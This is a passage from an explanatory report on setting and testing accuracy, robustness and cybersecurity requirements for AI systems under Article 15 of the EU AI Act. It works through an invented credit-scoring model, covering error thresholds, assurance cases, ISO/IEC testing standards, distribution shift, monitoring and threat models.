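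That calculation counts only the bank's costs. If a rejected applicant loses another €600 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, a wrongful rejection costs €1,000 in total and the cut-off rises to 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%, which is the bank's actual cut-off. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower the cut-off. Someone therefore has to decide whose losses to include. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighting two errors against each other assumes that their harms are comparable, which is contentious when one of those harms is a death from an undetected cancer.

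Comparing the system with the process it replaces requires less arithmetic. In the last recession, the bank's old scorecard and loan officers missed 38% of defaulters and wrongly rejected 13% of creditworthy applicants, so the vendor could promise to do better on both. But this assumes the old process was acceptable, when it may have been poor or unfair. If people did the work before, the provider must also decide whether to compare the system with the average person or the best one.

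The performance a system needs also depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a specialist only if their family doctor notices something suspicious. An AI system that replaces the dermatologists' checks should outperform them. A system that only supplements family doctors' examinations might be acceptable with lower performance.

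A provider can use definitions from sector norms instead of inventing its own, but it then also accepts the priorities behind those norms. Under EU banking rules, for example, a borrower is generally in default after more than 90 days of missed payments on a material debt. These rules exist mainly to keep banks solvent, and a model that satisfies them could still turn away many people who would have repaid.

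Agreement with affected groups brings in people whom the other methods can overlook. Hawkins and colleagues name stakeholders, including domain experts and users, as a source of risk criteria. In lending, the users are bank staff, so the vendor would have to seek out applicants or an organisation that represents them. Applicants also disagree among themselves, because people at risk of rejection benefit from a lenient model, while approved borrowers may pay for its missed defaults through higher interest rates. In the example, a consumer organisation accepts a wrongful-rejection rate of 12% in a recession, provided the rate does not exceed 14% in any age group.

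Whatever the justification, the limit must also reflect the state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC's draft describes as what people currently accept as good practice. The state of the art need not include experimental research, so a provider does not have to match the best laboratory result. However, the provider would struggle to defend a limit that competing products comfortably beat.

The vendor settles on a miss rate of at most 35% and a wrongful-rejection rate of at most 12%. If 9% of applicants would default in a recession, these limits allow up to 1,575 missed defaults and 5,460 wrongful rejections a year. Managers who sign off on the limits should see these counts as well as the percentages.

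### The finished specification

The last step is to name the evidence, its owner and the events that require a re-check. The owner should have the authority to stop a release. Re-checks are needed because the evidence covers only the conditions tested. If unemployment reaches 9%, the vendor no longer has grounds for its claim, even if the model still works well.

| Element | Invented credit-scoring model |
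|---|---|
| Clause | Article 15(1): consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |
| Obligation | Accuracy stays consistent in a recession |
| System boundary | Model version 4.2, its data pipeline and the 20% cut-off; loan officers' reviews do not count as a safeguard |
| Intended purpose | Initial decisions on consumer loans of up to €15,000 for adults in one EU country |
| Harms | Creditworthy people lose access to affordable credit; others take on debts they cannot repay; the bank loses money |
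| Claim | Both error rates stay within their limits when unemployment rises from 5% to 8% |
| Metrics | Miss rate; wrongful-rejection rate, overall and by age group |
| Acceptance criteria | Miss rate at most 35%; wrongful-rejection rate at most 12% overall and 14% in each age group; the upper end of each 95% confidence interval must meet the limit |
| Justification | Improvement on the old process (38% and 13%); the consumer organisation's condition on age groups |
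| Evidence | Signed report of a test on records from the last recession that the developers did not use in training, with credit-bureau data on rejected applicants |
| Owner | The vendor's head of model validation, who is independent of the development team |
| Re-check events | New model version or data source; different cut-off; new type of loan or applicant; unemployment above 8% |

Condensed to a sentence, it can stand beside the kind of specification that a provider should avoid:

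| Bad | Good |
|---|---|
| The model shall be robust to economic change and at least 90% accurate. | With unemployment at 8% and a cut-off of 20%, version 4.2 shall miss at most 35% of defaulters and wrongly reject at most 12% of creditworthy applicants, with no age group above 14%. |

Even in a recession in which 9% of applicants defaulted, a rule that approves everyone would be 91% accurate and would meet the bad specification. The invented model would fail it in an ordinary year, with 88.8% accuracy. The bad specification also leaves the tester to decide what "economic change" means.

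A limit of two percentage points on the rise in the overall error rate would be better, but still too loose. With 50,000 applications a year, it allows 1,000 more wrong decisions, all of which could be wrongful rejections. Even the good specification may be wrong, because 12% may be too many. But the vendor has recorded its reasons, so an auditor can challenge that figure.

### Mappings and benchmark suites

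*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's duties for high-risk systems to ways of checking them. It groups the duties under 11 requirements: the seven from the EU's expert group, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It then divides these into 48 sub-requirements, with 66 activities for verifying them.

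Each activity is either a control, such as confirming that a record exists, or a test of how the system behaves. Each targets one or more of four things: the data, the model, the processes and the final product. Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Robustness has the most tests, with five among its seven activities, including stress testing and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. All five accountability activities are controls.

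Buscemi and colleagues worked with the Swedish manufacturer Scania to try the mapping on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks. The results show that the mapping leaves gaps. For stress testing, the team recorded that it had evaluated baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, but it gave no detection rate that the system had to reach. The entry on drift (changes in the data over time) is an instruction to monitor for it, so a reader cannot always tell finished work from plans. The entry on whether affected users and communities took part in design describes a review by security experts and engineers.

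The mapping is most useful for finding gaps. For example, a provider can go through the 66 activities and notice that it has never tested a fallback. The provider still has to decide how well the fallback must work. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) describes two German methods that go further towards measurement. Under a guideline from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, developers analyse the risks, set measurable targets, list measures to reach them and then argue that the measures suffice. This process is close to the seven steps above. VDE SPEC 90012, from Germany's electrical engineering association, breaks down values such as transparency into criteria, indicators and observable facts. This helps buyers compare products, but the document sets no minimum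 standards.

In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a benchmark suite built on an early technical interpretation of the AI Act for large language models. They translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, chose benchmarks for them and evaluated 12 models, finding shortcomings in robustness, safety and fairness. Buyers can use the scores to compare models on the same tests, but the scores do not show whether 0.8 is good enough for a bank. The models of 2024 are now long out of date.

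In its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, the EU asks providers of the most capable models to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. These providers again have to set the threshold themselves, because the EU did not turn benchmark scores like these into pass marks.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. It explains why a test result supports a claim, which the result alone does not show. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

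Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top. Below it, a strategy explains how the claim divides into smaller ones, and the tree continues down to the evidence. Context and assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. For the credit model, the main claim would be that both error rates stay within their limits in a recession. The vendor might argue this separately for each rate and mark the use of credit-bureau data for rejected applicants as an assumption.

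AMLAS applies this approach to machine learning in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in a ready-made argument pattern. If verification shows that a model misses a requirement, they may have to go back to the data or reconsider the requirement. The method mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before release, as a typical credit-scoring model does. But it was written for the safety of autonomous systems, so a lender would have to adapt it.

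Its main gap is again that it does not set the threshold. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk as an input from the wider safety process, and they explicitly assume in their top-level argument that the requirements given to the model are correct. An auditor who reads only the model's assurance case could find no flaw in the argument that the model meets its limit, even if that limit is wrong.

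AMLAS is also laborious. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), written by the developers of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that AMLAS results in 34 pieces of safety evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work with few supporting tools, and for focusing more on development than on the period after release. A vendor of credit-scoring software would therefore need to add its own monitoring and specify which events trigger a re-check.

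Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They see a particular risk in much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), which tends to justify a release after development has finished, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. They also criticise a published template that gives no argument linking its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

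OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, tests of whether a model behaves as intended and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and unintended behaviour after release. In a safety case, a developer would have to argue that such safeguards are enough.

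Starting the argument during training answers part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, but it does not make the argument independent, because a company that reviews its own safety case also decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments help develop third-party expertise and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules. Outside review would matter most for the risk threshold, where a developer under commercial pressure has the strongest reason to be lenient.

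### General-purpose models

Most of the seven steps depend on knowing what a system is for. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and its provider cannot foresee every system that others will build on it. Without a single intended purpose, the provider cannot define who will be affected, which existing process to compare the model with, or how serious an error would be, since a mistake that is trivial in a draft email could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

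The Act reduces the problem by applying Article 15 to high-risk systems and setting separate duties for general-purpose models. If the bank uses a language model to read payslips for its credit decisions, the resulting system has an intended purpose, and its provider can follow all seven steps. But that provider does not control the language model itself, so the specification should name the model's exact version and require a re-check whenever the supplier changes it. Testers should run the whole system on the bank's own documents, because the supplier's benchmark scores may come from very different material.

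As a partial substitute for a threshold based on use, the model's supplier can publish performance under many stated conditions, without a pass mark, and let customers apply their own limits. The supplier then makes the value judgement when it chooses which tasks and languages to test. A Maltese bank, for example, learns little from an average dominated by English.

The supplier can also base a threshold on a harm that would be unacceptable whatever the purpose, such as help with building a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) organises the company's assessment around such risks, which it calls "systemic". It uses the term for both systemic risks under the EU Act and catastrophic risks under California's law on frontier AI. The supplier then compares what someone could do with the system to what they could already do with a search engine and textbooks. The harm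 is much harder to estimate than for loans, because there is little or no record of the worst outcomes.

The bank still needs its own specification even if it uses either substitute. A model could stay within every limit on catastrophic misuse and still misread one payslip in a hundred, which would affect 500 of the bank's 50,000 applications each year.

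## Testing robustness to ordinary changes in conditions

The vendor of the invented credit-scoring model promises that two error rates will stay within set limits when unemployment rises to 8%. This promise specifies both things that Tamponi and colleagues ask about any claim of robustness, namely which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). They define a system as robust to a given kind of small perturbation if it performs similarly with and without the perturbation.

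If the vendor promised only a "robust" model, two testers could blank out the income field and reach opposite verdicts. One might pass the model because overall accuracy barely changes, while the other might fail it because wrongful rejections of self-employed applicants double. A third tester, interested in recessions, might not alter the income field.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, which changes matter depends on the use, the data and the model. A model used for loan decisions is exposed to recessions and half-completed forms. Different types of data are damaged in different ways, such as blur in images, typos in text, and blank or wrongly scaled fields in tables. Models also differ in sensitivity. A decision tree's estimate jumps when an applicant's income crosses a split point, while a linear model's estimate changes gradually, so a tester would try more incomes near the tree's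 split points.

Similar systems can need very different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, to detect disease. One team trained its model to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. The other team, working on kidney cancer, attacked its model with six methods at three strengths each. A hospital can't use the tuberculosis result to judge how well the model would withstand attacks. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to the others. The tests below cover changes that are not intended to deceive the system.

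### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of guidance on such tests for neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a model behaves. For example, a proof might establish that changing a particular applicant's income by up to €100 never alters the decision. The proof covers every value in that range, which no set of trials can do. But as AESIA points out, a proof of this kind holds only for the case examined, so each applicant needs a separate one.

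Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to ordinary changes in conditions. ISO (2025) circulated a draft in December, and voting closed on 28 April 2026. The ISO catalogue still lists it as a draft.

The draft distinguishes unusual conditions inside a system's intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Buyers can use tests on Austrian speakers to see how the recogniser would perform outside its domain, but these tests do not imply that the provider recommends that use.

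It then offers two main ways to measure robustness. A tester can run the system on normal and abnormal data and measure the drop in performance. This method suits the recession test, where the two sets of records come from different people. Or the tester can make one specific change to each case and count how many cases fail. This method suits the missing income field, because the same applicant appears in both versions.

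Either way, the organisation must set and justify a threshold before the test, but the draft gives no figures. The draft also warns that some of the more mathematical measures, such as the curvature of a network's outputs, are useful only for comparing models and should not be treated as absolute evidence of robustness.

The series does not cover the logistic regressions and decision trees that many lenders use. The two basic measures do not depend on the type of model, so those lenders can use the methods, but they cannot claim to conform to the standard. Following the standard would not give anyone a presumption of conformity under the AI Act either.

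### Corrupted and missing inputs

To test how a system handles damaged inputs, a tester takes normal records, damages one field in each, runs both versions through the system and counts how many outputs change. The tester does not need to know the right answers, which is very useful in lending because it takes a year to find out who defaults.

The count of changed decisions measures stability, not correctness. A model that ignores income will change no decisions when income is missing, and a changed decision may correct an earlier mistake. Where outcomes are known, the tester should therefore also compare error rates.

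Operating records are the best guide to how severe the test conditions should be. If 4% of the bank's applications arrive without an income and none lacks more than three fields, testing should start at those levels and then remove more fields until the model breaches its limit. The bank then knows how much more missing data the model can handle than it currently receives.

A robustness test is weaker when the amount of change it applies is chosen for convenience. In one of AESIA's examples, a provider tests a system that helps police detect false reports by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report. The guide does not justify the 5%, and random substitutions produce sentences that no complainant would write.

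Random deletion has the same weakness in the loan model. Incomes go missing for a reason, for example because self-employed applicants have no payslips. If a tester deletes incomes at random from complete records, most of the altered records will belong to employees. Fields also go missing together, and ISO's draft requires testing meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones.

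### Rare cases

A model can score well on average and still fail on inputs that are unusual but well within its intended use. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* reports a test for such failures across several types of model, four datasets and two clinical prediction tasks. With guidance from doctors, the researchers created additional cases of seriously ill patients. When predicting deaths in hospital, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases. An ordinary test set may contain too few critically ill patients for such failures to lower the average score much.

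Testers should select rare cases by how much harm an error would cause, because selecting by frequency would leave them out. For the loan model, these might include applicants with no credit history, recent immigrants, and people who have just paid off a large debt. Complaints and past errors are good sources of other cases.

Ten such cases can reveal a defect but not how often it occurs. Invented cases may also combine values that never occur together in a real person, and any list will omit cases that nobody thought of.

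### Data from other places and periods

Testers check for distribution shift by running the model on records from another hospital, country or year. Medical researchers usually report the result as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A model's performance can drop a lot when conditions change. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye surgery, cites one model whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on outside data, and another that fell from 0.964 to 0.875 with a different surgeon and imaging set-up. Some decline is normal, according to a large review cited in *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, in which over 80% of validation studies reported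 a lower score than the original developers had, with a median drop of 11%.

Many developers never test their models on independent data. *From assistant to collaborator* examined 83 studies of AI for kidney failure. Of these, 97.6% tested the model on data from the same source as its training data, 26.5% used an independent dataset, and none included a prospective clinical trial in its main evaluation.

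Results in radiology are more favourable. Most of the models covered by *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* kept an AUC of at least 0.90 at outside sites, but specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) and calibration (how closely its predicted probabilities match actual rates) often worsened.

The bank's decisions depend on calibration. Suppose the model estimates a 15% risk for applicants who in fact default 25% of the time. It may still rank everyone in the right order, leaving its AUC unchanged, but the bank would approve people whom its 20% cut-off should exclude. If a vendor reports only AUC after a shift, the bank won't see this error.

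Testers can study real shifts of increasing severity by choosing several datasets that differ from the development data by increasing amounts, since they cannot adjust a real shift directly as they can added noise. For shifts over time, the vendor should build the model on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones, because a random split puts records from the same years in both sets and hides the change.

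Data from another hospital cannot show what caused a drop in performance, because hospitals differ in patients, equipment and habits all at once. Success at one outside site also does not guarantee success at the next. *From Algorithm to Bedside* illustrates this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers checked the model at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

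### Inputs from real users

Tests can also differ from real use in who writes the inputs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

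Participants received help from one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, used any source they liked. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

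The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. This kind of omission partly explains why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model offered.

The usual tests before release did not predict this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better with the models than the real participants had, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real participants.

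These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people who are ill may take more care. Still, much of the gap arose because the test gave the models a complete description of the case, while real users often left details out. A bank makes the same mistake if it tests a payslip reader on clean scans when its customers send phone photos of creased paper.

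### Failures of connected components

A loan model depends on credit bureaus, databases and other software. Owotogbe and colleagues note that interactions between components can cause failures even if the model itself works. Buscemi and colleagues include "chaos engineering" among their tests, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in an environment that resembles the live one. They might cut off the credit bureau for an hour, supply last month's data, or send incomes in cents instead of euros. The wrong units are probably the most dangerous of these faults because they trigger no error message.

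The test measures whether the system detects the fault, how many wrong decisions it makes before detecting it, and how long it takes to recover. Past incidents help engineers decide how severe the fault should be. If the bureau's longest outage was six hours, the vendor should test an outage of at least six hours, then repeat the test with the backup also unavailable. Even a thorough programme covers only the faults that engineers thought to cause, and a test environment rarely carries the same load as the live system.

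Moving the model to new hardware is another such change. Different chips may round numbers differently, which can move a borderline applicant over the cut-off. ISO's draft recommends checking that the model still meets its thresholds after such a move, and AESIA advises providers to test on hardware that matches the final system.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the vendor wants to show that a missing income changes fewer than 1% of decisions. If the true rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no changes in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, which gives:

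*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, the result is 298.1, so the vendor needs 299 trials with no changed decisions. If some decisions change, it needs more trials to support the same limit, and the formula must add up the probabilities of seeing no changes, one change, and so on up to the number allowed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
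|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The vendor has to choose a column before testing starts. If it runs 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one changed decision, the model gets a second chance to pass. A model with a true change rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Good models also often fail small tests. If a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With 628 trials and two failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 39%. A vendor that is confident in its model should therefore pay for a larger test.

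The best sample for the missing-income test is applications that arrived without an income and whose applicants supplied it later. The vendor scores each one twice, with and without the figure, and counts the decisions that differ. If none of 299 decisions differ, the vendor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would change. The bank receives 2,000 such applications a year (4% of 50,000), so it can expect fewer than 20 changed decisions a year. If the limit must hold in each of four age groups, the vendor needs 299 applications from each, or 1,196 in all.

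The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another. That assumption fails if the vendor takes 30 applicants and makes ten slightly different versions of each. The ten versions will tend to pass or fail together, and in the worst case the 300 results count as only 30 trials, which support a limit of about 9.5%. Joint applications from couples cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A sample from a single week also causes it if one faulty update affected everyone that week.

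The formula also assumes that the sample represents future applications. A larger *n* does not repair a sample made up only of salaried employees.

### Designing for change

Developers can prepare a model for damaged inputs through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of records to the training data. If some copies lack an income, the model learns to rely more on other fields. The final test should include kinds of damage that the developers left out of training. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the model can handle the alterations it was trained on.

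Fallback rules take over when an input or component fails. AESIA describes a system that ranks employees for promotion and may lack information about some of them. The system lists employees whose records contain less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps. It also offers an alternative ranking that estimates the missing information from colleagues with complete records. Asking staff to fill the gaps is safer, since estimates can mislead if the employees with incomplete records differ from the rest, for instance because they have been on parental leave.

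For the loan model, a simple rule would be to ask for the missing income before scoring the application, and to hold applications during a bureau outage instead of rejecting them. AESIA also recommends that, as a last resort, the system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. A lender can accept the resulting delay, but in a hospital, switching off a monitor could be worse than leaving a degraded one running.

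A system can also withhold a decision when its prediction is uncertain. The loan model might refer every applicant with an estimated risk between 15% and 25% to a loan officer. The vendor should then report what share of applicants are referred, what kinds of applicants they are, and the error rates for the rest, because a model can look accurate if it refers all the hard cases. Referral would achieve little at the hypothetical bank because its officers confirm almost every rejection.

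Declining also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and models can be wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar data. Buscemi and colleagues list a test of whether a model's confidence matches its performance. Testers should repeat it on shifted data, where confidence is least reliable. ISO's draft notes that if robustness relies on handing control to an operator, the test can focus on how well the system detects when to do so.

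### Monitoring after release

Test results become outdated as the world changes. ISO's draft requires organisations to keep collecting representative data from live use and to check it against the thresholds from the original tests, at intervals that depend on the risk.

A bank learns about a default months after its lending decision, but in the meantime it can at least check whether its applicants have changed. The population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, compares the share of applicants in each band at two points in time. For each band, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The analyst then adds the results for all bands to get the index.

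| Income band | Share at release | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Index | | | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so this change would not trigger an alarm, even though the share of low-income applicants has grown by half. If 3% of applicants in the high band default, 5% in the middle band and 15% in the low band, the overall default rate rises from 6% to 7.2%, or from 3,000 to 3,600 would-be defaulters a year.

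The index can also miss a change completely. AESIA distinguishes drift in the inputs from drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the index measures only the first. If a large employer closed and the default rate in the low band rose from 15% to 25%, but the three shares stayed the same, there would be 1,000 more would-be defaulters a year and the index would be zero. The index can also miss changes within a band or in the combination of two variables.

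Monitoring should therefore include signs that appear before a default, such as a first missed payment, and rejection and complaint rates for each group of applicants. Each alarm needs a threshold and a person who must act on it.

Analysts can also try to estimate current performance without waiting for outcomes. AESIA suggests methods that infer it from the model's confidence, but these depend on good calibration, which drift may already have damaged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) divides the task into estimating how well the model is performing now and estimating how much performance the operator would regain by repairing a particular fault in the live system. It warns that an estimate can be inaccurate if it represents only one of several sources of change occurring together. Any such estimate needs checking against real outcomes as they arrive.

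### Feedback loops

Retraining on recent data is the obvious response to drift, but that data may reflect the model's own decisions, creating a feedback loop. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce such loops as far as possible and to mitigate any that remain.

The loan model shows how such a loop forms. In an ordinary year the bank approves 43,200 applicants, of whom 900 (2.1%) default, while the rate among all applicants is 6%. If the vendor retrains the model only on approved loans, the new version learns from people who are much less likely to default than the applicants it will assess. The data also leaves out the 4,700 creditworthy applicants whom the bank wrongly rejected. If the model is wrong about a group and rejects all its members, the bank will never get repayment records from that group that could correct the error.

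The Act does not make clear whether its paragraph on continuous learning also covers models retrained every few months, and a provider might argue that it does not. AESIA advises treating periodic retraining in the same way as continuous learning. This advice is sound, because biased decisions enter the training data just as easily when retraining is quarterly.

Corrections by staff do not necessarily break the feedback loop. In AESIA's police example, officers correct the labels of reports that the system misclassified, and the provider uses these corrections in later training. But if officers investigate a report less thoroughly because the system has labelled it false, they will rarely discover that it was true, so the corrections will omit the most serious errors.

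The bank's most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject and see who repays. Using the earlier figures of a €4,000 loss per default and a €400 profit per good loan, 200 loans to people with a 25% risk of default would lose about €140,000. They would also leave about 50 people with debts they cannot repay, so the bank would have to consider whether the experiment is fair. The credit-bureau records that the vendor already uses in testing are cheaper and harm nobody, but they are incomplete.

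Whichever data the vendor uses, it should test each retrained version before release. For systems that learn continuously, ISO's draft requires testing on both the new and old data and recording the results. A model retrained during a boom may predict current defaults better than its predecessor but have lost what it learned from the last recession.

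## Testing robustness to deliberate attacks

Unlike a recession or a blank field, an attacker deliberately looks for a model's weak points. Suppose the loan model wrongly approves one in every 1,000 altered versions of a bad application. A test with random alterations would put its robustness at 99.9%. But even someone who picks alterations at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works in 3,000 tries, and can then sell it to other applicants. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to security, and an attack test has to search for the worst case as an attacker would.

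### The legal line between accidents and attacks

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as dividing failures by cause, with accidental causes under paragraph 4, on robustness, and deliberate ones under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both and distinguish natural from adversarial robustness. Legal usage also varies. In discussing Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards. A buyer who receives a "robustness report" should check which kind the vendor tested.

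Nolte and colleagues find several problems with the division. One is that it conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include any event that could damage a system, including accidents. If that definition applies here, a power failure could fall under both paragraphs.

The required levels of protection also differ. Only paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. It is unclear whether providers must do more against accidents than against attacks. Paragraph 5 also ends its list of attacks with "model flaws", which are not attacks and which the Act does not define.

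The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity matters because of *Recital 77* of the AI Act. Under this recital, a high-risk system that also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements. This does not apply to robustness or accuracy, so a provider that classifies a robustness or accuracy failure as a cybersecurity failure may rely on evidence that does not count.

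Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties", but it is unclear whether these include loan applicants, because the bank invites them to fill in its form. A vendor might argue that an applicant who understates their living costs is an authorised user and so falls outside the paragraph. The vendor would still do better to test for such conduct, because the bank loses the same money whichever reading is right.

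### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for paragraph 5, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), went out for enquiry in May 2026. German comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and publication is expected in January 2027. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards.

The draft's clauses follow the order in which a provider would work. The provider determines the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and acceptable, and selects measures. For each item in paragraph 5, from poisoned data to model flaws, the draft has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. The part on testing has separate clauses for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red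 teaming. Other clauses cover what the attacker is assumed to know, which events trigger a test, and the acceptance criteria.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but its principles give providers considerable discretion. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. An auditor would therefore have to judge the justification as well as the test results.

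The draft is not fully clear about what counts as a model flaw. It defines a flaw as a weakness "that is exploited" to compromise a system, which might exclude a weakness that nobody has used yet, but a note says that flaws exist independently of attacks.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Without one, a tester can make almost any system pass by assuming a weak attacker.

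In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may know the whole model, including its parameters, may see only its outputs with their scores, or may see only the final answer. The researchers also follow a long-standing security rule that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks.

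For the invented loan model, the likeliest attacker is a dishonest loan broker who coaches clients.

| Part of the threat model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Approval for applicants who will default |
| Knowledge | The questions on the form and the bank's decisions on past clients, but not the model's scores or parameters |
| Permitted changes | Any answer the bank does not verify, such as living costs or the purpose of the loan |
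| Budget | Ten applications per client, with 20 working days to prepare |

The vendor can turn this into an acceptance criterion that testers with these powers must win approval for fewer than 5% of the past defaulters whom version 4.2 rejects. To show this with 95% confidence, they can succeed with at most two people in a random sample of 124. The model rejects 2,100 would-be defaulters in an ordinary year, so if brokers coached all of them and 5% got through, the bank would make 105 more bad loans and lose €420,000. Managers can decide whether that loss is tolerable. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) likewise has providers name an indicator of cybersecurity and the threshold for an appropriate level.

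Testers need to take particular care in choosing which changes to permit. Research on images usually allows only changes too small for a person to notice, and CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A loan broker has no reason to keep changes small. The draft's definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change, so it fits lending better.

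### Altered inputs, poisoned data and extraction

To test robustness to altered inputs, the tester starts with cases the system gets right and searches for permitted changes that make it fail. A tester with full knowledge of a neural network can use software to calculate which changes move the output fastest, while one who sees only the system's decisions must try variations and use the results to guide the search. The test measures the share of cases for which the search finds no change that causes a failure.

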